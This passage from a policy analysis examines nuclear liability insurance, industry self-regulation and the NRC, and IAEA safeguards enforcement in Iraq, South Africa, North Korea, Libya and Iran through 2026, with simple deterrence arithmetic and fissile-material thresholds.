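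The 47 years since Three Mile Island without another American meltdown are too few to show whether the industry is very safe or only moderately safe and lucky. Arceneaux and colleagues put the probability of core damage at 0.05 over ten years, apparently for all American reactors together. At that rate, the chance of going 47 years without such an accident is about 79 per cent. If the true risk were five times as high, the chance would still be about 30 per cent.

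In real terms, insurers now risk less of their own money at each site than they did in 1957, when they knew almost nothing about reactors. The first layer of coverage rose from $60 million in 1957 to $500 million in January 2024, but the 1957 figure is worth about $690 million in today's prices. The nominal increase therefore may not reflect growing confidence in the plants.

Even if safety clearly improved, it is hard to say how much insurance had to do with it. Taylor and Wolak offer four explanations:

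- INPO, the NRC and an industry research institute made operating procedures more standard.
- Companies merged, and the number of operators fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by about 2012.
- State regulators began to let owners earn more from plants that ran more of the time.
- Many plants started selling power at market prices, which rewarded reliability even more.

Insurance isn't on the list. French reactors, which had standard designs and one owner for many plants, reached high efficiency earlier than American ones. Experience alone probably accounts for a good deal of the American improvement.

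A cleaner test would need a control group of American operators outside the system, and there are none. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* notes that the operators have all stayed in INPO. INPO, NEIL, stricter NRC rules and public fear also followed the same accident and affected every plant at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid in the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about 15 cm of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than 1 cm thick held back the reactor's high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency cooling, as Three Mile Island did.

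The leak had gone on for years. Workers had seen rust and acid deposits on the lid during earlier shutdowns but had not cleaned it well enough to inspect the metal. The owner, FirstEnergy, had recently merged with the parent company of Three Mile Island, so it had particular reason to know what an accident costs.

All the checks were in place at FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse plant. INPO had been inspecting it for two decades, and the company's insurance depended on its INPO membership. The NRC's public indicators for the plant were good. In autumn 2001 NRC staff began to worry about cracked nozzles at reactors of this type and drafted an order to close Davis-Besse by the end of the year. They then let it run until mid-February, closer to the company's planned refuelling shutdown. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had influenced the decision.

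The plant stayed closed for two years at a cost of about $600 million, and the NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million. The company had far more at stake than any change in its premiums, but this did not help because its managers did not believe the lid was in danger. Insurers that base premiums on inspections also can't price a danger the inspections miss. Because no radiation escaped, Davis-Besse cost the liability insurers little and still counts as part of the industry's accident-free record.

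### When insurers act as regulators

Insurance can easily make an industry less safe, because a company that has passed its losses on to an insurer has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer does enough to outweigh moral hazard, for instance by inspecting customers, charging careless ones more, refusing to cover them, or paying for safety research. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, calls this improvement a "net regulatory effect" and asks when to expect it.

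He starts with what is wrong before anyone buys insurance. If a company ignores dangers that could bankrupt it, expects the government to rescue it, or is simply overconfident, an insurer has something to correct. If the company already takes enough care, insurance can only add moral hazard. Whether the insurer succeeds then depends on several conditions:

- The customers are few and large, so inspecting them is worth the expense.
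- The possible losses are so big that the insurer cannot wait for accidents to teach it the odds.
- The law makes clear who pays. Otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to fight claims than to prevent harm, and Trout cites cyber insurers whose lawyers help clients bury damaging information.
- Claims follow soon after the mistake. Asbestos insurers learned what they had covered only decades later, when many of the companies responsible no longer existed.
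- The insurer is a specialist, a mutual or a monopoly, so its competitors don't get the benefit of its safety research for free.

American reactors meet most of these conditions. They have a couple of dozen operators, one pool for liability, one mutual for property, and a law that settles in advance who pays. They fall short on claims, because a cancer may appear many years after exposure to radiation.

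Trout gives less weight to how much of the loss the insurer itself has to bear, and this is where the nuclear case looks weaker. Suppose an accident would do $50 billion of damage to the public and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, which is far higher than the real risk. A safety measure that costs $10 million a year would halve that chance. Under the current rules, the benefit divides as follows:

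| Who bears the loss | Loss | Value of the measure per year |
|---|---|---|
| Liability insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.25 million |
| All operators, through retrospective premiums | $15 billion | $7.5 million |
| Victims and taxpayers | $34.5 billion | $17.25 million |
| Total | $50 billion | $25 million |

The measure is worth $25 million a year and costs $10 million, so it should go ahead. But the liability insurers would save only $250,000 by insisting on it, and NEIL would save about $500,000 on its minimum property cover. Even if insurers and operators acted together, they would save only about $8.3 million, less than it costs, so on these figures alone a regulator would have to require the measure.

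Operators receive about nine-tenths of the industry's saving, which fits the accounts that describe chief executives putting pressure on each other while insurers stay in the background. Operators also fear a public backlash that could close their plants, and that risk alone might well make the measure worth paying for.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Free-market critics argue that operators should buy whatever cover the market demands, with no congressional cap on their liability. *Nuclear Power* (2026), from the American think tank AIER, proposes leaving both insurance and safety to "market conditions". These critics consider the cap a subsidy, because victims or taxpayers bear the largest losses and operators pay nothing for that protection.

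The cap is a subsidy, but a rough estimate suggests that its average value is small. Arceneaux and colleagues' figure works out at about 0.005 core-damage accidents a year. Suppose one in ten was as costly as Fukushima and left $184 billion uncovered. The expected cost above the cap would then be

0.005 × 0.1 × $184 billion = $92 million a year

or about $1 million per reactor, close to what a one-reactor site pays ANI. The one in ten is a guess, and private insurers would charge several times the expected loss to take on such a risk, if they took it at all. The subsidy was worth more in the 1950s, when it decided whether companies built reactors.

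Defenders of liability caps reply that bankruptcy limits how much a company can pay, whatever its legal liability. Trout argues that a high cap combined with compulsory insurance can get more money to victims than unlimited liability for a company that can't pay. Japan's law, for example, sets no limit on what an operator owes, but after Fukushima the government had to finance much of the compensation and took control of the plant's operator.

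This answer works well for compensation but less well for safety. Even if the subsidy is cheap, operators and insurers leave a large part of the cost of the worst accidents out of their calculations, as the $34.5 billion in the example shows. Raising the cap would help a little, but someone other than operators and insurers would still have to manage the risks above it.

### The regulator behind the industry, and the 2025 order

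Self-regulation seems to need a government that could impose stricter rules. Trout cites work by Rees and Neil Gunningham arguing that the constant threat of more regulation helps keep INPO effective. *Changing Business as Usual*, by the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, similarly concludes that the offshore drilling industry will not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight, and that government can't do the job alone either.

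INPO's supporters can fairly reply that it often asks for more than the government does. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With INPO*, a 1991 study by US congressional auditors, notes that INPO's standards are broader than the NRC's rules and exceed their minimum requirements. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But INPO can be this demanding partly because the NRC sets minimum standards and can close plants that don't meet them.

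The NRC and INPO also work closely together. The NRC relies on INPO to oversee operator training, and INPO helped the NRC prepare *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, in which the country reports on its reactor safety to other governments. This cooperation saves work, but it makes both more likely to miss the same problem, as they did at Davis-Besse.

Market pressure may make a strong regulator more necessary. Taylor and Wolak warn that a plant selling at market prices has a reason to keep running when it should stop. In the summer of 2011, the price in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour, while a nuclear plant's running cost was about $15. At the $3,000 price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns almost $3 million an hour after running costs, about twice what an average site pays its insurer, ANI, in a year.

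On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC, as part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear power by 2050. The order told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application, to rewrite its regulations, and to reconsider its assumption that even small doses of radiation do harm. It also called for staff cuts. Three weeks later Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, which made the agency look less independent.

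The NRC has since produced more than 20 draft rules under the order, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. One would create a faster route for licensing large numbers of very small reactors. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) sees signs that recent reforms are working, including some that Congress began before 2025. It also warns that changing the rules can slow decisions, because the agency and the companies may need years to learn the new ones. It is too early to know how the order has affected safety, and because accidents are so rare, the effect may stay unclear for a long time.

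The order has already changed how the NRC supervises existing plants. Camacho reports that the agency is moving resources from oversight to licensing and plans to inspect power plants less often. Nieh defends the plans partly by saying that the industry has its own strong safety culture. In practice, relying on that culture means relying more on INPO.

Many of the companies that want to build the next reactors don't belong to INPO. Nine companies are in a government pilot programme for new designs, and in April 2026 only one of them, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. INPO says it is in contact with most of the leading newcomers, and many of them are still years from running a plant.

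Insurers may eventually push the newcomers to join INPO, since they use its standards to decide whom to cover and at what price. But many of the new designs produce less than 100 megawatts, and reactors that small are outside the retrospective premium pool. Their liability is still capped at the old limit of $560 million, with the government covering up to $500 million of it. An accident at one of them would hurt the reputation of the other operators, but those operators would not have to help pay for the damage.

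Aalo Atomics, another company in the pilot programme, said it was too early to commit to INPO's system because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Meanwhile, the NRC is justifying lighter oversight by pointing to the safety culture that INPO helped build.

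## Hidden programmes and the enforcement record, 1991 to 2026

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and for two decades the IAEA had no complaint against it. Inspectors went about twice a year to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, checked the reactor fuel and found all of it. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, a new team discovered that scientists had been working towards a bomb at the same site, in buildings the earlier inspectors had no right to enter.

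The 1971 model agreement limited routine inspections to places where Iraq had declared nuclear material. The IAEA could in theory request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had no evidence to justify one. Under the rules of the time, summarised in a footnote to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a state normally had to submit a new plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. Iraq could therefore lawfully build most of an enrichment plant in secret, although it broke its agreement once it processed undeclared uranium.

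Iraq's enrichment method was also unexpected. Its main plants separated the isotopes with large electromagnets, a technique the United States had used to make uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as wasteful. Much of the design was public, and export officials were mostly looking for centrifuge parts. The consultants of 1946 had warned of this problem.

Iraq's magnetic enrichment programme had produced only about a kilogram of low enriched uranium when bombing stopped the work in January 1991. Its emergency plan was more dangerous. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq decided to make a bomb from the highly enriched fuel in its inspected research reactors. Inspectors came that November and correctly reported that all the fuel was still there. Iraq admitted the plan only in 1995, after the man who had run its weapons programmes defected.

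In Iraq, the enforcement inequality, p × q × C > G, failed because p, the chance of timely detection, was too low. Other countries punished Iraq, but for invading Kuwait. In April 1991 the Security Council made unrestricted inspection a condition of the ceasefire. Even then the inspectors needed satellite photographs and a defector's account to know where to look. In June they chased lorries carrying the magnets away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air.

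### Finding what a state has not declared

In 1992 the IAEA's board closed the simplest gap by asking states to report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it, a rule known as modified Code 3.1. The board also confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections and use information from other governments. Over the next few years the IAEA added several ways to look for hidden plants.

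| Tool | What it can detect | What it needs from the state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sampling | Traces of enriched uranium or plutonium | Entry to the building or site | Shows little about quantity, and dust can come from elsewhere |
| Commercial satellite imagery | Construction, traffic and damage | Nothing | Cannot show what is indoors or underground |
| National intelligence | Purchases, plans and unknown sites | Nothing at first, then access to confirm it | May be wrong or selective |
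| Additional Protocol | Mines, workshops and research that involve no enriched material | Consent, declarations and access at short notice | The state can refuse to join |

In environmental sampling, an inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth and sends it to a laboratory, which can measure the isotopes in single particles weighing a few trillionths of a gram. Cleaning a building rarely removes every particle. In 2003 Iran delayed sampling at a workshop in Tehran for months and renovated the building in the meantime. Inspectors still found enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched, which proved that Iran's account of the workshop was false. But in 2005 the IAEA matched most of the highly enriched particles to contamination on centrifuge parts that Iran had bought through the Khan network, so the samples didn't show that Iran had made bomb material.

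Inspectors can use satellite images to decide where to ask questions. In early 2026 IAEA analysts saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. They could not see whether the vehicles were removing the uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused.

Intelligence services can find places that no inspector would think to visit, but they make mistakes and their governments have interests of their own. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi uranium purchase from Niger were fake. The United States invaded Iraq less than two weeks later, partly on the grounds that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, which turned out to be false. Using intelligence can also make inspectors look like spies. In November 2026, Iran complained that a $20 million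 American reward for information on its nuclear work might tempt IAEA staff to collect secrets for Washington, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in May 1997, is the largest addition to the agency's legal powers. A state that accepts it must declare its uranium mines, centrifuge workshops, fuel-cycle research and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for another building on a site they are already visiting. They can take samples, though the state may screen off commercial or military secrets. More than 140 states have the protocol in force. It remains voluntary, so the states that most worry other governments can stay out.

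Seeing more stages of the fuel cycle helps because a secret programme usually needs several sites. Suppose inspectors and intelligence services together have a 15 per cent chance each year of noticing any one of them. A state with one secret site then has a 44 per cent chance of hiding it for five years. A state with four has a chance of

0.85²⁰ ≈ 4 per cent

The 15 per cent figure is invented, and the chances are not independent, because one defector could expose all four sites. The approach also stops working when a state already holds highly enriched uranium, because it might then need only one small site for six weeks. At the same rate, the chance of noticing that site in that time is about 2 per cent.

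### South Africa

South Africa was outside the NPT when it built its six bombs, so building them broke no safeguards agreement. Foreign governments strongly suspected the programme. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a test site being prepared in the Kalahari desert, and American and Soviet pressure stopped the test. The programme continued for another twelve years. The weak term in this case was C, the harm that punishment would do, because the apartheid government was already under an arms embargo and had less to lose than most governments.

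South Africa's gain from having a bomb, G, eventually fell. Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, the Soviet threat faded, and President F. W. de Klerk wanted to end his country's isolation. South Africa dismantled the weapons, joined the NPT in July 1991 and declared its highly enriched uranium. It did not say what the uranium had been for until de Klerk told parliament in March 1993.

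The IAEA then had to check the output of an enrichment plant that had run for over a decade without inspectors. Its staff used the plant's operating records to work out how much uranium-235 it should have produced, and compared this with the amount in the product and the waste. They also interviewed former staff, examined what remained of the weapons and watched workers fill in the test shafts. South Africa had destroyed many of the design documents, which made the history harder to check. By late 1993 the IAEA had found no sign that material was missing.

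An estimate like this has the same measurement errors as any other balance at a large plant, so it could not prove that every kilogram was there. The IAEA could be fairly confident because the government opened its records and let inspectors go where they asked. South Africa is good evidence that inspectors can verify disarmament by a state that wants to convince them, but we can infer little from it about a state that doesn't.

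### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but put off its safeguards agreement until 1992. It then declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. Within months, IAEA samples showed that this was untrue.

The samples gave the date of separation. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so afterwards the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 rises from zero as

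e^(0.0485 × t) − 1

where t is the number of years since separation. The ratio is about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. Plutonium from one operation should have one age. The North Korean samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and the plutonium did not match the waste. The IAEA therefore knew that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted, but not whether the difference was a few grams or enough for a bomb.

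In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in North Korea, and the board saw American satellite photographs of them. North Korea refused the inspection, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, less than a year after the agency's first inspection, the board made a formal finding against North Korea and reported it to the Security Council.

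The Council responded in May with a resolution that asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. China, which opposed sanctions, abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but in 1994 it unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how the reactor had been used. The American government considered bombing the reactor, but Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, and a war might have killed very many people.

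North Korea agreed that October to freeze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze kept some 8,000 fuel rods out of the reprocessing plant for eight years. The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb on 9 October 2006.

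The failed term was q, the chance of punishment after detection. It was low largely because punishment would also have hurt the countries imposing it. South Korea risked bombardment, and China risked refugees and the collapse of a neighbour. The Council imposed sanctions only after the test, and by then C was also too small. Högklint recounts that in later talks North Korea secured oil, the release of $25 million in frozen funds and its removal from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, but had gone back on the deal by 2009. IAEA inspectors have not worked there since. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told its member states in September 2026 that the weapons programme was continuing in breach of Council resolutions, according to Diario Libre's *Grossi insta a la comunidad internacional a reafirmar su compromiso* (2026).

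### Libya

Libya was an NPT member under inspection, but the IAEA missed its purchases from the Khan network. Timely detection came instead from American and British intelligence. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi announced that he was giving up the programme, and within months the most sensitive equipment was on its way to the United States. He had been negotiating to end long-standing sanctions, and Högklint thinks it unclear whether the invasion of Iraq that spring was decisive.

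The reward disappointed Gaddafi, and by 2005 Libyan officials were complaining that they felt cheated. In 2011 NATO bombed his forces during the uprising in which rebels killed him. North Korean officials then said Libya had been wrong to trust the West, and Iran's leaders praised their own decision to continue their nuclear programme. Both governments had reasons to say so anyway, and North Korea had tested its first bomb five years earlier, but the next government that considers such a deal will still know how Libya's ended.

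### Iran and the 2015 agreement

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Under the old 180-day rule Iran did not yet have to declare the plant, but inspectors soon found that Iran had concealed experiments with nuclear material for years. The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, as Newsday reports. Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 and, without ratifying it, applied it until February 2006, when the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council.

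This time the Council acted before there was a bomb. Russia and China voted for four rounds of sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, and American and European restrictions on oil and banking added much more pressure. According to Högklint, inflation and a falling currency made Iran willing to negotiate. Iran, the five permanent members of the Council and Germany reached an agreement in July 2015.

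Iran agreed to limit enrichment to 3.67 per cent for 15 years and its stock of enriched uranium to about 200 kg. It also resumed applying the Additional Protocol and let inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops, which ordinary safeguards do not cover. In return, most sanctions ended. The IAEA reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but in May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States and restored American sanctions.

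The inequality used so far leaves out this problem, because it assumes that other countries punish only cheats. Let s be the chance that a state suffers the punishment for some other reason, whether it cheats or not. Only the remaining part of the punishment then depends on its behaviour, and the test becomes

p × q × (1 − s) × C > G

In the earlier example of firmer punishment, the left side was 120 and G was 100, so the state was deterred. If s is 0.2, the left side falls to 96, which is less than G, and the state is no longer deterred. The American withdrawal gave Iran good reason to think that s was high, because Iran had kept the agreement and still lost much of the sanctions relief.

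### From the stockpile to the strikes

Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying both the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. In April it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which no other non-nuclear member of the NPT has done. The next table uses the IAEA's estimate of Iran's enriched uranium held as uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, on 13 June 2025. The last two columns use the formula and assumptions from the section on inspection, and treat the highest enrichment level in each group as the group's average.

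| Enriched up to | Uranium | Possible bombs | Work left for each bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 1 | 2,090 units |
| 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 10 | 1,200 units |
| 20% | 184.1 kg | 1 | 430 units |
| 60% | 440.9 kg | 10 | 110 units |

A hidden plant with a capacity of 1,000 units a year could therefore turn some of the 60 per cent uranium into material for one bomb in about 40 days. Building the bomb would take longer. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg stock and estimated the remaining 8 kg from Iran's operating records.

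The next finding of non-compliance arose from a dispute over older activities. The IAEA had investigated Iran from 2002 to 2015 and opened a new inquiry in 2019 (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025, *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*). On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board ruled that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate properly over undeclared material and activities at several places. Israel attacked Iran the next day. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

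Before the war, the IAEA had seen "no indication" of a systematic weapons programme in Iran, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. Högklint writes that Iran had resumed its weapons programme after the 2015 agreement collapsed, but that claim goes further than the agency's evidence. Iran's uranium stockpile was certainly far larger and more enriched than its civil reactors needed.

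In September 2025 Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on a procedure for bringing inspectors back. Britain, France and Germany had already started the "snapback", which restored the old UN sanctions under a clause in the Security Council resolution that backed the 2015 agreement. JNS's *IAEA Iran blocking access to nuclear sites hit by US Israeli strikes* reports that Araghchi had warned this would end the Cairo agreement. The sanctions returned in late September. On 20 November the IAEA board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, for a resolution demanding full compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement that day.

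The snapback came closer than anything else in nuclear governance to what Bernard Baruch wanted in 1946. The Security Council had to vote to keep the sanctions lifted, and any permanent member could block that vote, so a veto could only bring sanctions back. The procedure worked, but Russia and China do not accept that the old resolutions are in force again. Najafi (2026) cites their refusal in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* as an argument for ignoring the resolutions. Baruch's critics had said that voting rules would matter less than what the great powers were willing to do, and here they seem to have been right.

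### What inspectors can see now

Inspectors visited some undamaged Iranian sites after the first war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after the latest round of indirect talks in Geneva, and verification stopped. The heaviest fighting ended in April, though Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi, accuses the United States of resuming attacks in the summer.

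Before June 2025 the IAEA carried out hundreds of inspections in Iran each year, totalling more than 1,000 person-days, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* By November 2026 inspectors had access only to the Bushehr power station, one of Iran's less sensitive sites. They visited it in June and, The Business Times reports, twice more in the three months to mid-November.

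Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, including four enrichment plants. The IAEA does not know the exact location of the fourth plant, which is at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it for the first time in June 2025 but cancelled when the war began. In his report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, and that it did not know where the 440.9 kg of more highly enriched uranium or the 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium was.

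Najafi argues that the attacks have made inspection impossible, and that treaty law allows a state to suspend a duty in such circumstances. The IAEA itself withdrew for safety reasons, so the argument has some force at bombed sites during a war. The argument is weaker for paperwork. Iran still owes the agency a written report on the damaged plants and their uranium, and the IAEA offered to examine the design of the fourth enrichment plant at an office in Tehran. Najafi also points out that inspectors have never reported the diversion of even "one gram", but the board can act without proof of a diversion.

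Normal inspections look unlikely to resume soon. Iran's deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors could not visit damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and the United States had met Iran's demands, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Trump suggested the same week that he might not need a deal. Grossi has asked Iran to take smaller technical steps first.

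### The Security Council's record

The IAEA can only report a violation, so q depends heavily on what the Security Council does next. The main cases are these:

| State | Board's report | Council's response |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Condemned the breach, with inspections and sanctions already in place after the war |
| North Korea | 1993 and 2003 | An appeal in 1993, and sanctions only after the 2006 test |
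| Libya | 2004, after it had agreed to disarm | Welcomed the decision |
| Iran | 2006 | Four rounds of sanctions by 2010 |
| Syria | 2011 | No action |
| Iran | 2026 | A meeting with Grossi in October, with new penalties unlikely |

The Council has only once responded to an IAEA report by imposing sanctions on a state that had neither lost a war nor tested a bomb. That state was Iran, after 2006, and all five permanent members agreed. When they disagree, the Council usually takes no action, as with Syria. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building in secret. The IAEA board reported Syria to the Council four years later, but Russia and China opposed any action. The IAEA settled its remaining questions only after the Assad government fell. Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026) reports that Grossi credited the new government's openness.

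The board can also cause delay. Its Statute requires it to report non-compliance, but it took 15 months to report Iran after the finding of June 2025. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, lists the meetings at which members postponed the report to give Iran more time, and says that Iran's cooperation did not improve. The delay was a poor test of whether giving Iran more time would work, because Israel and the United States bombed the country twice during that period.

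The board finally reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026. Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) expects little concrete action because Russia and China can veto it. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi again asked for immediate access when he addressed the Council in October. For Iran today, the Council therefore adds little to q. The chance of an American or Israeli attack is much higher, and neither government needs the Council's agreement to attack.

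### Has force upheld the system?

Supporters of military action can point to results. The 1991 war ended Iraq's attempt to build a bomb quickly from reactor fuel, and the inspections that followed dismantled the rest of its programme. Syria never rebuilt its reactor. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, assessed that the strikes of June 2025 knocked out nearly 22,000 Iranian centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the three main sites (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). Grossi said that the attacks had "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to build a bomb, and in October 2026 he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair the damaged sites.

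But the figure of 22,000 covers plants that inspectors knew well. Inspectors have not seen Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how many machines the country has elsewhere. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes a tunnel complex near Natanz, known as Pickaxe Mountain, which showed no visible sign of attack in June 2025 and seemed close to completion. Iran has said it will make centrifuges there, and the institute thinks there might also be room for an enrichment plant.

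Bombing works best on a large building in a known place, such as Syria's reactor. It works much less well on 440.9 kg of uranium, which would fit in a single lorry, or on what engineers have learned. After Israel destroyed a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into the secret enrichment programme that inspectors missed. Historians disagree about how much the attack caused this, since Iraq was already interested in a bomb, but the attack did not end the effort.

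Force therefore raises q and can lower p, and both matter. For punishment that also ends the programme, the earlier test amounts to

p × q > G / (C + G)

If G is 100 and C is 150, p × q has to exceed 0.4. With inspectors present and p at 0.8, the break-even chance of attack after detection is 50 per cent. If the inspectors leave and p falls to 0.4, it rises to 100 per cent. These numbers are invented too, but they show why a government that relies on bombing still needs somebody to find the targets.

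The strikes' effect on Iran's motives is harder to know. Iranian officials were already debating the value of a nuclear deterrent before June 2025, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* noted at the time. There is no public evidence that Iran has since decided to build one, and it has stayed in the NPT. But two wars in nine months have given it a stronger reason to want protection, and the first began the day after an IAEA finding. Iran now says its enemies use inspections as legal cover for attacks. Other governments may worry about the same thing when they decide how much to show inspectors.

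On the evidence so far, the attacks probably made an Iranian bomb less likely in the short term, because they destroyed most of the known plants. They also left the outside world much less able to detect progress towards one. Returning inspectors will have an accurate starting figure for the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, but some of it may be under rubble. If a tenth of the stock, enough for one bomb, were missing, Iran could say that it was buried.

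## How stable the nuclear threat has been, 1945 to 2026

The nuclear threat has been stable in the sense that nuclear weapons still depend on the same two materials as in 1945. The Hiroshima bomb used highly enriched uranium, which inspectors in Iran are looking for today, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. A rule about kilograms of plutonium therefore means the same thing now as it did in the 1970s, whereas a limit on the computing power used to train an AI system can go out of date in a few years.

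The claim does not cover how a country makes the material, who might steal it, or which governments want it, all of which have changed.

It also has small exceptions. Acton notes that the United States has tested warheads containing uranium-233, which reactors make from thorium, and that India's plans for thorium reactors could lead to large-scale production. Neptunium-237 would also work in a warhead, but nobody has separated much of it. Existing rules treat uranium-233 like plutonium, so it would not surprise inspectors.

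### Numbers that have lasted

The IAEA still plans its inspections around the significant quantities that its advisers proposed in 1977. The rules against theft use different numbers, from the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which governments adopted in 1979. The convention sorts fresh material into three categories, and Category I needs the strongest protection. The uranium figures give the weight of uranium-235 only.

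| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | 500 g to 2 kg | 15 to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | 1 to 5 kg | 15 g to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 10–20% | Never | 10 kg or more | 1 to 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched to less than 10% | Never | Never | 10 kg or more |

The Category I amounts are a quarter or a fifth of the IAEA's significant quantities, probably because a thief could collect material from several places. In 2005 the convention's members extended it from international shipments to material inside their own countries, but they did not change these amounts.

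The significant quantities could be wrong even though they have lasted, because changing them would take agreement among many governments, and a poor number could survive for a long time. But their critics mostly argue about how skilled a bomb designer might be, and don't claim that anyone has found a way to build a bomb without nuclear material.

### From diffusion plants to centrifuges

The route to highly enriched uranium has changed a great deal. For most of the Cold War the main method was gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers in turn. The first large American plant, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, was about half a mile long. Diffusion takes roughly 2,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity per separative work unit, the measure of enrichment effort used earlier, and a modern centrifuge takes about 50. A French diffusion plant with a capacity of 10.8 million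 units a year therefore needed

10.8 million × 2,400 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 3 million kilowatts

or the output of about three large reactors. Centrifuges could do the same work with around 60,000 kilowatts.

The difference matters more for a small secret plant. Miller's hidden centrifuge plant, described in the section on inspection, would fit in an ordinary industrial building. A diffusion plant needs so many stages that it is hard to build on a small scale, and satellite images would probably show the building and its power supply.

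Centrifuges are also easier to copy from stolen designs. Urenco's technology reached Iran and North Korea as well as Pakistan, and Acton thinks Brazil and India may also use designs taken illicitly from the company. The move to centrifuges lowered p, the chance of timely detection, even though inspectors were looking for the same material as before.

Exporters adapted slowly. The group that kept the trigger list added a detailed list of centrifuge parts only in 1984, nine years after Khan took the designs to Pakistan.

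Lasers may be the next route to enriched uranium, though their development has been slow. An earlier American laser programme ended in 1999 after 27 years and more than $2 billion. In October 2026 a proposed laser plant at Paducah, Kentucky, passed its final environmental review, and the developer of the technology expects a final licence in early 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Governments have had decades to decide how to inspect such plants, and now have little time left to do so.

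### Where the 20 per cent line should lie

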